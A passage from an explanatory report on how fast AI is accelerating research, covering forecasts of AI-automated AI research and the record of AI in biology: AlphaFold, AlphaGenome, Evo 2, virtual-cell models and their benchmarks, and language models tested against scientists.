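The earliest date has another weakness. The authors ran their existing model many times and kept only the runs in which AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large. The surprise could mean that the world is on one of the model's rare fast paths, or that the model is wrong. They looked for mistakes in the model but reached no strong conclusions. When they also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2 times in May, the dates became later.

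In November they also calculated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, though in August they had judged that events overall were moving more slowly than in the scenario. Both can be right, because the November figure covers only how much AI speeds up progress.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training chatbots and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, made similar predictions the same month, speaking only for himself. If nothing slows development, he sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government within a year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reproduces lectures in which he expects much faster gains within a year or two, as AI automates AI research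 the way it has already automated mathematics.

BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that the board member thinks AI brought more advances in mathematics in October than the previous decade had. He asks what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He grants that machine learning is messier and more limited by computing power, but companies are also investing much more in automating it. The comparison is reasonable for work with a measurable result, such as making training code run faster. It is weaker for ideas that researchers can test only in a large training run, which takes far more computing power than checking a formal proof.

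### How far the evidence conflicts

Naam's figures from OpenAI and Google seem to contradict all this, because agents there reliably finish only short pieces of real research work. He includes the AI Futures Project's recent updates among the forecasts he considers misleading. But he uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable detail. He also measured the length of real tasks that agents can handle at two companies, while METR measured how fast test scores are rising at a third company.

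These findings are compatible, because METR warns that its index consists of easily checked tasks and so may exaggerate the acceleration. The real conflict is over 2027, because AI could replace researchers entirely only if it did well at the messy work on which Naam finds it furthest behind. He also thinks the gap between forecasts and real work is widening.

A change in training methods can also speed up AI progress, even if AI does none of the research. Epoch AI examined an earlier acceleration on four measures and found that two separate trends best fitted three of them, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The reasoning models improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. Reasoning models appeared about a year before October 2025, so they don't directly explain METR's result,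 but a later change in training might explain part of it. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025.

The estimated speed-up also depends on the starting rate. METR says Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 25% higher than the one METR used, the speed-up falls from 1.9 to about 1.5. In the other direction, METR notes that some growth rates have risen further recently, and that its index has sometimes understated improvements in real-world impact.

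Anthropic's figures were lower at first. In its August risk report, the company said its models had not reached an important threshold in its safety policy, which Rodriguez describes as AI speeding up research enough to make two years of progress in one. According to Mowshowitz, the September document on Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Anthropic and METR differ partly because METR included models that Anthropic finished later. But METR also disagreed with the August report, concluding after a review that it "overall understates" the acceleration at the time.

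Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold already. By Rodriguez's description, only progress caused by AI should count, which is about 1.7 years of progress in one year by METR's central figures. That is slightly below the threshold, but the gap is well within the uncertainty. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's own answer.

A controlled experiment comparing the same researchers with and without AI would be far more informative, but The Decoder notes that it would be hard to organise. METR struggled to find software developers who would do part of their work without AI for $50 an hour. Researchers who believe AI makes them 12 times as productive would presumably be even less willing.

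## Predicting proteins and reading genomes

The measurements so far come mostly from software, mathematics and AI research. In biology, the strongest evidence that AI can outdo people comes from a single problem, predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. The shape largely determines what the protein can attach to, and so what it does in the body. Laboratories can read a sequence cheaply, but measuring a shape takes months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that around 100,000 different proteins had a measured shape, out of billions of known sequences. It describes DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which can predict the shape of a medium-sized protein in about a minute.

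### A blind contest

Nobody can tell by looking at a string of 300 amino acids how it will fold, so AlphaFold 2 was compared with other programs, and all of them were judged against laboratory measurements. Since 1994 researchers have compared such programs every two years in a contest called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* describes the procedure. Laboratories tell the organisers about structures that are not yet public, so no program can have memorised the answers. The organisers release only the sequences, teams send in their predicted shapes, and independent assessors score them blind.

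For one of the main scores, the global distance test (GDT), a computer lays the predicted shape over the measured one. It then finds the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.) The score is the average of the four percentages:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

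If the percentages are 60, 80, 90 and 98, the score is 82 out of 100. Assessors can also calculate a typical error in ångströms by squaring the distance between each predicted and measured position, averaging the squares and taking the square root.

Scores rose slowly from the mid-1990s to 2016, and difficult proteins remained out of reach, according to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*. In the 2020 round, AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best entry. Both figures leave out the worst-fitting 5% of each protein. AlphaFold 2 was also accurate outside the contest, with a median error of 1.46 ångströms on 3,144 newer protein chains that had no close relative among its training structures.

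### From a sequence to a shape

Given a human protein, AlphaFold 2 first searches databases of more than two billion sequences for related proteins in other species. It then lines them up in a table with one row per protein and one column per position in the chain.

This table contains indirect evidence about the protein's shape. When two amino acids are far apart in the chain but touch in the folded protein, a mutation that makes one bulkier may stop the protein from working unless the other becomes smaller. Over millions of years, the two positions therefore tend to change together, so a correlation between two columns suggests that the positions are close in space.

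The program keeps a second table that holds its working estimate of how each pair of positions is related. Both tables pass through 48 blocks of a neural network. The blocks rely heavily on attention, which calculates how much each entry should draw on every other entry. A correlation in the first table can change an estimate in the second, and the new estimate affects how the next block processes the first. The network also updates its estimates for pairs in groups of three positions, or triangles, because distances in real space must be consistent. If A is 5 ångströms from B and B is 5 from C, then A and C can't be 20 apart.

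To build the protein's shape, the program then treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece, with all the pieces starting at the same point and facing the same way. It repeatedly calculates how far to move and turn each piece, and lets the chain break in the process, which makes it easier to correct one region without disturbing the rest. It then feeds the result back through the whole network, for four passes in all. Jumper and colleagues extracted the intermediate shapes and found that easy proteins settled within the first few blocks of the network. For a difficult protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, the program rearranged the structure through most of the network.

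AlphaFold 2 gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how well the distances around it will match a measured structure. In a test on 10,795 chains, the scores followed the true accuracy fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.76. Biologists can use the scores to see which parts of a prediction to rely on.

DeepMind trained the network on measured structures released before May 2018. It then used a first version to predict the structures of about 350,000 proteins that nobody had measured, kept the confident predictions, and trained a new network on a mixture of these and the measured structures. Accuracy still drops substantially when the initial search finds fewer than about 30 related sequences, and having more than 100 adds little.

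### What the successors can do

By 2024, entrants had largely solved the original problem. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that in that year's contest they missed none of the overall folds of single protein domains, the compact units that make up larger proteins. The organisers closed the 2026 round in September and scheduled the results for 29 November (CASP, 2026). DeepMind has since broken up the AlphaFold team. In *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, Randolph writes that scientists are not alarmed, partly because the program has largely done what it was built to do. Outside researchers are continuing the work. One result is an open atlas of structures predicted by a program called ESMFold2, which Callaway and Naddaf (2026) describe in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*.

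Predicting how proteins fit together with other molecules is now the harder problem. It matters to drug companies because most drugs are small molecules that work by lodging in a pocket on a protein. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts such combinations, but its accuracy drops when the pocket and the drug are unlike anything in its training data. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of DeepMind, says that its own system, IsoDDE, does much better. Infobae's *La inteligencia artificial acelera la creación de nuevos medicamentos* (2026) reports the company's claim that IsoDDE succeeded on 50% of the hardest cases in a benchmark called Runs N' Poses, over 26 percentage points more than AlphaFold 3.

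Antibodies are also hard to predict, because the part that grips a target varies so much between them. Buntz (2026) reports in *Alphabet-spinoff Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1 billion in quest to ‘solve all disease’* that IsoDDE correctly predicted about 76% of the contacts between antibodies and their targets, compared with 48% for AlphaFold 3. He adds that open programs now roughly match AlphaFold 3, but their developers can't see how IsoDDE works. The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* says nobody has independently replicated the company's results. Even if they are right, the best system fails on half of the drug-binding problems that least resemble its training data, which is a big limitation for anyone looking for a new kind of drug.

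### Proteins without one shape

AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape that a protein would most likely have in the public database of measured structures. Many proteins have more than one shape. Haemoglobin changes shape as it picks up oxygen, and this change lets it load oxygen in the lungs and release it elsewhere. Even a perfectly accurate prediction of one shape can leave out the movement that makes the protein work. According to *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024*, CASP began testing predictions of alternative shapes only in 2022, as a pilot category, so there is far less evidence about how well programs predict them.

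Other proteins, or long stretches of them, have no stable shape. One is tau, which forms tangles in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. A low confidence score can help identify these disordered regions, but a single set of coordinates can't describe their changing shape.

Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025) conclude from the 2024 contest that the effects of mutations and the details of irregular regions remain hard to model, although predictions of single-protein backbones have barely any room left to improve. Even the right shape may not be enough to predict a mutation's effect, since the haemoglobin that clumps together in sickle-cell disease has almost the same shape as normal haemoglobin.

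### Why it worked

Transformer, a publication about AI, argues that protein structure was one of biology's most tractable problems for a machine. DeepMind had a huge store of clean data, knew exactly what the program should produce, and could check the result with methods that biologists already used. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, likewise stresses that AlphaFold depended on decades of experimental work. The success therefore rested on three conditions:

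1. The question was well posed: given a sequence, find the positions of the atoms.
2. Scientists had spent decades measuring structures and putting the answers in a public database.
3. An objective score showed how close each prediction was to the truth, and a blind contest kept the comparison honest.

These conditions are a good test of whether the same success is likely elsewhere in biology. The measurements can be incomplete. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, found that experiments had covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins. That was enough because proteins share many structural patterns and biologists had collected so many sequences from other species.

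### AlphaGenome and the rest of the genome

Only about 2% of human DNA contains instructions for making proteins. The other 98% includes much of the DNA that controls when and where cells use those instructions, and most of the genetic differences between people. A changed letter there can raise or lower a gene's activity in the liver without affecting it in the brain.

DeepMind's AlphaGenome predicts such effects. It takes a stretch of one million DNA letters and predicts 5,930 kinds of laboratory measurement along it (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*). These measurements include how much RNA a given type of cell makes from each position, how the cell cuts and joins that RNA, which parts of the DNA are open to other molecules, and which distant parts touch. Some layers of the network detect short patterns of letters,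 and attention layers connect patterns that are far apart.

DeepMind trained AlphaGenome on measurements from human and mouse cells. To predict a mutation's effect, a researcher runs the model on the DNA sequence once with the usual letter and once with the changed one, then subtracts the first prediction from the second. This takes about a second on one chip. *GIA* (2026), a study of genetic effects on ageing, reports that DeepMind has already done this for all of the roughly nine billion possible single-letter changes.

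The developers held back parts of the genome during training, then compared the model's predictions for those parts with real measurements. It beat the best existing model on 22 of 24 tests. They also tested it on known human variants, where it matched or beat the best competing model on 25 of 26 tests.

AlphaGenome beats earlier models, but its predictions can still be inaccurate. One test used variants, or DNA letters that differ between people, that seem to change a gene's activity. AlphaGenome's predicted effects had an average rank correlation of 0.49 with the measured ones, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The previous best was 0.39. Most of AlphaGenome's correlation comes from predicting whether a variant raises or lowers activity. When the researchers compared only the size of the effects, ignoring direction, the correlation in a set of 17,675 cases was 0.10.

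AlphaGenome is much more accurate when it predicts a large effect. If researchers accept only predictions strong enough that the direction is right 90% of the time, they can still use it for 41% of these variants, compared with 19% for the earlier model Borzoi. This helps geneticists who have many candidate variants to sort through.

AlphaGenome can nearly always take in both a gene and the region that controls it, because 465 of 471 experimentally confirmed pairs lie within a million letters of each other. But it still underestimates the influence of very distant regions, and Avsec and colleagues say that the work of capturing control from more than 100,000 letters away is still unfinished.

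They had also not tested it on predicting how gene activity differs between individuals, a known weakness of models like this. A likely reason is that such models are trained mainly on a standard reference genome, which shows how genes differ from one another, and rarely on versions of the same gene from thousands of different people.

*BEND 2.0* (2026) shows how hard this is with a much simpler method, a linear formula fitted to the DNA surrounding 557 genes in 729 people. Using each person's own DNA improved the correlation with gene activity by up to 0.062 for new people when the formula had been fitted to the same genes in others. The gain was practically zero for new regions of the genome. A linear formula can't carry much from one gene to another, so this is weak evidence about AlphaGenome's limits. But it suggests that good results on familiar genes don't predict good results on unfamiliar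 ones.

### Evo 2 and the record of evolution

Evo 2, from the nonprofit Arc Institute, learns from DNA alone. Like a language model, it predicts the next letter from up to a million letters before it. The largest version has 40 billion adjustable numbers, and its developers trained it on 9.3 trillion letters from over 128,000 genomes across all forms of life, according to *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet*.

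Harmful mutations tend to die out, so they are rare in the genomes that survive. Researchers use this to score a mutation without giving Evo 2 any medical data:

score = log P(changed sequence) − log P(original sequence)

P is the probability the model gives a sequence. A strongly negative score means the change makes the DNA look unlike any sequence that has survived evolution. The method could easily miss a mutation that causes disease only in old age, because such a mutation hardly affects how many children people have.

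Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* reports that an AI model separated harmful from harmless variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, with over 90% accuracy. Other tests give very different results. The table shows the AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random harmful variant as more harmful than a random harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Test | AUC |
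|---|---|
| 839,000 human variants, with an added classifier | 0.997 |
| Farm animals, all types of variant together | 0.921 |
| Farm animals, harmful and harmless variants of matching types | 0.844 |
| 309 variants of the human gene ACVRL1 | 0.797 |
| 39 of those variants, which other programs also scored | 0.708 |

The top figure is from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, and is still under peer review. Evo 2 was not trained on human genetic variation, but Goodfire added a small classifier that uses the model's internal representations. The farm-animal results come from *Evo 2*, Arc Institute's review of the model's first year. They suggest one reason why large mixed tests give high scores. Some types of mutation are nearly always worse than others, so a program can score well just by recognising the type. When researchers removed that advantage, the AUC fell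 from 0.921 to 0.844.

The lowest figures are from *Beyond the Black Box*, an outside study of a gene whose mutations cause malformed blood vessels. On the 39 shared variants, DeepMind's more specialised AlphaMissense scored 0.935. The sample is tiny, and the study used a smaller version of Evo 2 with a window of only 8,192 letters. Still, a doctor has to judge one variant of one gene, and this test is closer to that task than an average over hundreds of thousands of variants.

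DNA models only partly meet the three conditions. Researchers can ask a precise question about a single DNA letter in a single cell type, and they have many measurements to learn from. But few of those measurements compare the same cell type in different people, and the scores for harmfulness rely on medical labels that are sometimes wrong or missing.

### Prediction and explanation

Of the four meanings of "understand", AlphaFold clearly meets the one about predicting outcomes. It predicts the shapes of ordinary single proteins better than any person or earlier method. It doesn't explain how a chain folds, because the steps inside the network are successive estimates of the final shape, not the movements of a real protein. Its predictions can help people intervene, but by August 2026 Isomorphic had not yet given any of its molecules to a person.

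AlphaGenome's predictions are less accurate but come closer to explaining causes. Some patients with a form of leukaemia have mutations that lie outside any gene but switch on a nearby one, TAL1, which drives the cancer. Given one of these mutations, AlphaGenome correctly predicted activating chemical marks at the site and more RNA from TAL1. The researchers then changed the surrounding DNA letters one at a time in the computer and traced the prediction to something laboratory work had already identified, a new docking site that the mutation creates for a protein called MYB. They also found a second pattern nearby that seemed to matter, but its function is still unknown.

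This is a partial causal explanation, and the second pattern is a hypothesis that a laboratory could test. But the explanation stops at the extra RNA. How the extra RNA makes a blood cell cancerous depends on the rest of the cell, which AlphaGenome does not model.

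## Predicting how cells respond

To predict whether extra TAL1 RNA will make a blood cell cancerous, a model would have to trace its effects through thousands of other genes. Biologists trace such effects by deliberately changing a cell, for example by switching off a gene or adding a drug, and measuring how the cell responds. These changes are called perturbations. A virtual cell is a computer model meant to predict the responses, including those to perturbations that were not in its training data.

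Predicting how a cell responds to a perturbation is a closer test of understanding human biology than predicting a protein's shape. A protein usually folds in much the same way in any cell, but the same perturbation can affect a liver cell and a nerve cell differently because they use different genes. The task is also more directly relevant to medicine, since a drug is a perturbation. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that about 90% of drugs fail in clinical trials because they work poorly or have unintended side effects. A model that could predict how diseased and healthy cells respond might help researchers reject some of these drugs earlier.

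### From RNA counts to a prediction

Most virtual cells rely on measurements of gene expression. A laboratory isolates thousands of cells, labels the RNA in each one and counts the molecules that come from each gene. Each cell becomes a list of about 20,000 numbers. In a method called Perturb-seq, researchers also use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn different genes up or down in different cells. They then compare these cells with untreated ones to see which other genes responded. They usually express the response as a log fold change:

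change = log₂(expression after / expression before)

A change of 1 means that expression doubled, and a change of −1 means that it halved.

Developers often train a model in two stages. They first give it the lists of numbers for millions of untreated cells, hide some of the numbers in each list, and adjust the network until it can fill them in from the rest. A model trained this way on broad data is called a foundation model. The developers then train it on perturbation experiments. For each experiment, the model receives the numbers for an untreated cell and the name of the altered gene, and an algorithm adjusts the network until its output resembles the measured result.

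If the training data contain no experiment on a gene, the model needs another way to connect it with genes that the data do cover. GEARS, a program from 2023, uses a public catalogue of gene functions, so it can make similar predictions for genes involved in the same process. Foundation models such as scGPT are supposed to have learned the relationships between genes from untreated cells. For a new drug, a model can use the drug's chemical structure.

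Researchers may score predictions by the distance between predicted and measured expression, or by the correlation between predicted and measured changes. They may also check whether the model identified the right genes as having changed, or whether its prediction for one perturbation is closer to the real result for that perturbation than to the results for others. These measures can give conflicting results. If a model predicts every change to be ten times its actual size, the correlation is perfect even though the predicted expression is far from the measured expression.

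### A baseline worked by hand

A model's score means little without a baseline, a simple prediction rule that the model must beat to show that it has learned something. Suppose researchers turn up gene A, then gene B, then both, and measure three other genes. The invented numbers below are expression levels on the log₂ scale.

| Gene measured | Untreated | A turned up | B turned up | Sum of the effects predicts | Both turned up, measured |
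|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Y | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Z | 4 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6 |

The additive baseline adds the level with A to the level with B and subtracts the untreated level. For X this gives 7 + 6 − 5 = 8. Its only biological assumption is that the two effects don't interfere. The baseline fails for Z, perhaps because A and B act through the same switch, which A alone already turns fully on.

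The distance between prediction and measurement is the square root of the summed squared errors. The additive baseline's only error is 2, at Z, so its distance is 2. Predicting no change gives √(3² + 1² + 2²), or about 3.7. A deep-learning model must get below 2 to beat the additive baseline. A model that predicted 6 for X, 8 for Y and 6 for Z would get the interaction at Z right, but its distance of about 2.2 would still be worse than the baseline's because of its errors on X and Y, which the baseline predicts exactly.

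### Deep learning against simple rules

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) made this comparison on real data. The researchers tested five foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) and two other deep-learning models, GEARS and CPA. Three of the foundation models were not designed for the task, so the researchers added a simple component to convert those models' output into gene expression.

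The data for double perturbations came from K562, a line of leukaemia cells that laboratories have grown for decades. In earlier work, researchers had increased the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single perturbations and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other 62 pairs. This was done for five random divisions of the pairs, and error was measured on the 1,000 most highly expressed genes. Every model had a substantially larger error than the additive baseline, which used no data from the pairs.

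The additive rule is hard to beat because it is usually about right. Among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, the researchers found 5,035 clear interactions, or about 4%. A model could therefore predict some interactions correctly and still have a larger total error than the additive rule, as in the invented example. But the researchers also tested how well the models identified interactions, and none did better than a baseline that always predicts no change. The models rarely predicted that two genes would have a stronger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, and those predictions were seldom right.

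The researchers then tested perturbations of single genes that the models had not seen, using three more datasets. One baseline ignored the perturbed gene altogether and always predicted average expression across the training perturbations. The other was a linear formula:

predicted expression = b + gᵀWp

Here b is the average for the measured gene, g is a list of ten numbers describing that gene, p is a list of ten numbers describing the perturbed gene, and W is a grid of 100 weights fitted to the training data. No deep-learning model consistently beat either baseline.

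Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, all from laboratory cell lines, but they chose data that the developers of GEARS, scGPT and scFoundation had used. They also asked the models' developers to check their code. Other groups reached similar conclusions. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025), a study from the drug company Pfizer, found that a simple method beat the best deep-learning models. *Systema* found that simple averages did about as well as CPA, GEARS and scGPT across ten datasets.

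Weak comparisons had made the models look better. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* compared GEARS on single genes with a rule that predicted no change, a method based on a network of gene interactions, and CPA. It did not include the plain average that later proved hard to beat.

### What observation cannot settle

In the 2025 test, the same linear formula consistently beat the other methods when its description of each perturbed gene came from perturbation experiments in a different cell line. Training on huge collections of untreated cells helped only a little. The reason for this difference affects any attempt to learn biology from observation alone.

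Suppose two genes, M and N, are both active in growing cells and quiet in resting cells. M might switch on N, or a third gene, R, might switch on both. Both explanations could produce the same measurements of untreated cells, in which case neither more of those measurements nor a larger model could show which is right. Researchers could find out by turning M down in growing cells, because N's activity would fall if it depends on M but N would stay active if only R controls it.

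Statisticians distinguish the two questions as

P(N is low | M is low) and P(N is low | do(M is low))

The left-hand expression is the chance that N is low in a cell where M happens to be low. The right-hand expression is the chance that N is low after someone has forced M down, which is what a drug developer needs to know. A strong correlation alone is not enough to show causation, but observational data can suggest which genes to test and, with additional assumptions, can sometimes support a causal conclusion.

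Perturbation data also leave some causes unclear. If N falls when researchers turn M down, M could act on N directly or through a chain of twenty other genes. *PertReason* (2026) introduces a benchmark that checks the proposed chain as well as the predicted result, because a model can predict the right result from the wrong chain. Such a model may fail when the intervention changes, for example from turning down a gene to blocking its protein with a drug.

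### Better measures and newer models

A common reply to the poor results is that the tests used bad measures. Palla explains in *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded* that cells often respond to any genetic change with the same general stress, or by changing how fast they divide. An average of all the treated cells includes these shared changes, so it can score well without any information specific to the altered gene. He discusses measures that give more weight to the specific response.

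This is a fair criticism of the usual scores, but it doesn't show that the models predict well, because the shared changes can raise their scores too. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review of such models, says that foundation models do better on some measures in several recent benchmarks, and that the "jury is still out". It recommends choosing measures to suit the intended use, because otherwise researchers could easily try many and report the one that favours their own model.

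Another reply is that the models in the 2025 test had too little perturbation data. Arc Institute, the nonprofit behind Evo 2, trained its State model on nearly 170 million untreated cells and more than 100 million treated ones, from 70 cell lines. One part of State represents the cell's condition and the other predicts how a perturbation changes it. Myllia Biotechnology reports that State was 50% better than existing methods at distinguishing the effects of different perturbations, and twice as accurate at finding the genes that changed. Myllia sells perturbation data, so it has an interest in promoting this result. Also, if earlier deep-learning models were worse than an average, State could improve on them and still be no better than the average.

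Google's *CellGemma* makes a more relevant comparison. Google says the model, trained on 564 million cell states, captures nearly 50% more biological signal than a simple statistical average. It also says laboratory tests confirmed some of the model's predictions about which drugs make resistant tumour cells vulnerable to CAR T therapy, which uses engineered immune cells to attack cancer. But the average is an easier baseline to beat than the best method in the 2025 test, a formula that borrows results from another cell line. Simple methods have also improved. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports that its simple method did at least as well as deep-learning models on four datasets.

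### The Virtual Cell Challenge

Arc Institute runs the Virtual Cell Challenge, an annual contest based on unpublished experiments, to create conditions like those behind AlphaFold's success. In 2025 the institute measured about 300,000 human embryonic stem cells after reducing the activity of 300 different genes. Entrants received some of the results and had to predict others in the same kind of cell. More than 1,200 teams took part.

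Three measures determined the ranking: the average error, the overlap between predicted and real lists of changed genes, and whether the predictions distinguished one perturbation from another. Almost every model had a higher average error than the baseline, but the rules didn't penalise this, so teams could ignore it. Teams could also raise their score for distinguishing perturbations just by making their predicted changes larger.

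Some entrants exploited the scoring more directly. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) reports that certain mathematical transformations could give random data a better score than the top models. *Virtual Cell Challenge Shenanigans* (Chu) describes setting the untreated cells' expression near zero, then predicting those cells' real average expression for every perturbation. This made strongly expressed genes appear to have responded, although the prediction contained no information about the altered gene.

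Arc Institute acknowledged the problems and added a prize for the best average rank across seven measures, which the biotechnology company Altos Labs won. Arc concluded that models did not yet consistently outperform naive baselines across all measures, though they had improved at distinguishing perturbations and finding genes whose activity changed. The team that won the main prize, from BioMap Research, combined deep learning with basic statistics, such as how often each gene's activity had changed in the training experiments.

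The 2026 contest was harder. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that teams had to predict responses in cell lines for which they had only measurements of untreated cells. They could use any other data, and six measures contributed to the final score. DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) gives the leading results for 300 genes in three unfamiliar cell lines:

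| Team | Score | Main resources |
|---|---|---|
| Illumina, a maker of DNA sequencers | 0.4399 | Its own atlas of perturbations in over 200 cell lines |
| FlowState, two independent researchers | 0.3348 | 222 public datasets from 128 studies |
| X-team, from the drug company Xaira | 0.3263 | A foundation model trained on over 37 million cells, plus earlier experiments |

All three teams started with results from real experiments in other cells and adjusted them for the new cells. They could do this because earlier researchers had already turned down nearly all of the 300 genes in other cells. Public data covered 277 of them in K562 cells and 298 in two other cell lines. The contest therefore tested whether a model could transfer a known response to a new kind of cell, and hardly tested whether it could predict the effect of turning down a gene for the first time.

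Even the transfer was limited. Arc Institute compared how different cell lines responded to the same perturbation. The real responses had a similarity of 0.55, compared with 0.77 to 0.89 for those predicted by the ten leading models in the validation round. The models had learned what cells have in common but missed much of how they differ. David Burke, one of Arc Institute's AI advisers, said the models did not yet add much beyond using a real measurement from another cell line.

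The models also predicted too many effects. A perturbation in the validation data typically changed 22 to 44 genes significantly, while Illumina's model typically predicted about 500. Even if its list contained every real change, more than 90% of the genes on it would be false positives. The model's predictions were the best in the contest, and Illumina (2026) calls them "highly accurate", but a biologist would still need to run the experiment to find out which genes had changed.

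### Paying for more data

Illumina's large lead suggests that more perturbation data help, although FlowState came second by carefully making public data comparable and using them. The largest effort to collect more data is the Virtual Biology Initiative, led by Biohub, the research organisation founded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan. Biohub's *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (2026), released on 7 October, confirms $1.8 billion in funding, data, computation and technology.

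| Contributor | Amount | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Biohub | $500 million | Funding it had announced in April |
| US Department of Energy | Over $500 million | Measurement, modelling and computation over five years |
| US National Institutes of Health | Over $500 million | Datasets and other resources built with earlier federal spending |
| Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and Meta | $300 million | Funding for technologies and datasets |

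Only about $800 million of this was newly announced future investment. The data will eventually be public, but companies that pay for data can use them privately first, for one year according to Exame's *Zuckerberg atrai Google e governo dos EUA para megaprojeto de IA* (2026).

Alex Rives, Biohub's head of science, expects accurate predictive models within five years, according to CNA's *US government, Google join Zuckerberg-backed Biohub in $1.8 billion push*. He says that current datasets contain hundreds of millions of cells and that an accurate model will need billions, and eventually trillions. In 2025, Arc Institute measured about 1,000 cells for each perturbation. At that rate, altering each of 20,000 genes separately takes 20 million cells for one cell type. Altering every possible pair takes about 200 billion, so a trillion cells would cover the pairs in only five cell types. Laboratories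 can't measure every combination of genes, drugs, doses and cell types, so a useful model must predict many responses from far fewer experiments.

Data from more cells may not be enough if the measurements are poor. Cellular Intelligence, a company that builds cell models, reports that in a study of more than 2,000 combinations of models, tasks and noise levels, performance depended on measurement quality as well as the amount of data. Many current methods detect fewer than half of the RNA molecules in a cell, so it makes sense that Biohub has set aside much of its own money for better ways to measure cells.

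### From a cell line to a person

*How to Build the Virtual Cell with Artificial Intelligence* describes a simulator that would work across species and over time and help uncover mechanisms, a much more ambitious goal than that of the present contests. Today's leading models mostly predict the RNA in one kind of cell at one moment. In *How did we get a regression model to the top*, Turbine, a company that entered the 2025 contest, calls RNA "only a fingerprint" of the cell's internal state. Two cells with similar RNA can differ in how active their proteins are, or in whether they will survive another day of treatment.

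*Toward trustworthy virtual cells* places predicting a perturbation's effect near the start of a sequence of increasingly hard tasks. Later tasks include predicting what a cell will become, predicting how groups of cells behave in a tissue, and choosing a drug. Each needs new kinds of evidence. For example, a tumour contains blood vessels and immune cells as well as cancer cells, and they continually affect one another. A model trained on cancer cells grown alone in a dish has no examples of these interactions.

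In the body, a drug also has to reach the right organ at a sufficient dose. The liver may break it down too soon or turn it into something toxic. A drug that works on a tumour may also harm the heart. Accurate predictions for every cell type would help, but researchers would still need to model how cells affect one another through the bloodstream, hormones, nerves and immune system, and account for differences between patients.

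Infobae's *Qué son las células virtuales y por qué generan optimismo* (2026) reports that Eric Xing of GenBio hopes people will eventually be able to test drugs on a virtual version of their own cells. Andrea Califano, a cancer biologist who heads Biohub's New York branch, expects AI to revolutionise biology but warns of enormous exaggeration. His caution seems justified because the best models still struggle to predict what is distinctive about a single cell line. Many of the cells that matter most in disease are also rare, hard to grow outside the body, or dependent on the tissue around them.

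## Testing language models against biologists and doctors

Unlike a virtual cell, which learns from measurements of cells, a general language model learns biology mostly from what people have written. It is also much easier to compare with people, because researchers can give a biologist and a model the same questions. On many of these tests, the models now do better than specialists. But beginners given access to such models in a real laboratory gained much less than the test scores would suggest.

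### Predicting the result of an experiment

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) introduced a test called BrainBench in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. It covers new results, while most science tests cover what researchers already know. Each of its 200 questions shows two versions of a recent neuroscience paper's summary. One is real, and the other has a different result but still reads naturally.

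The people chose the version they thought was real. For the models, the researchers calculated how surprising each version was, using a measure called perplexity:

perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n]

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave the first fragment of text, p₂ the probability it gave the second, and so on for all n fragments. A model that gave every fragment a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice.

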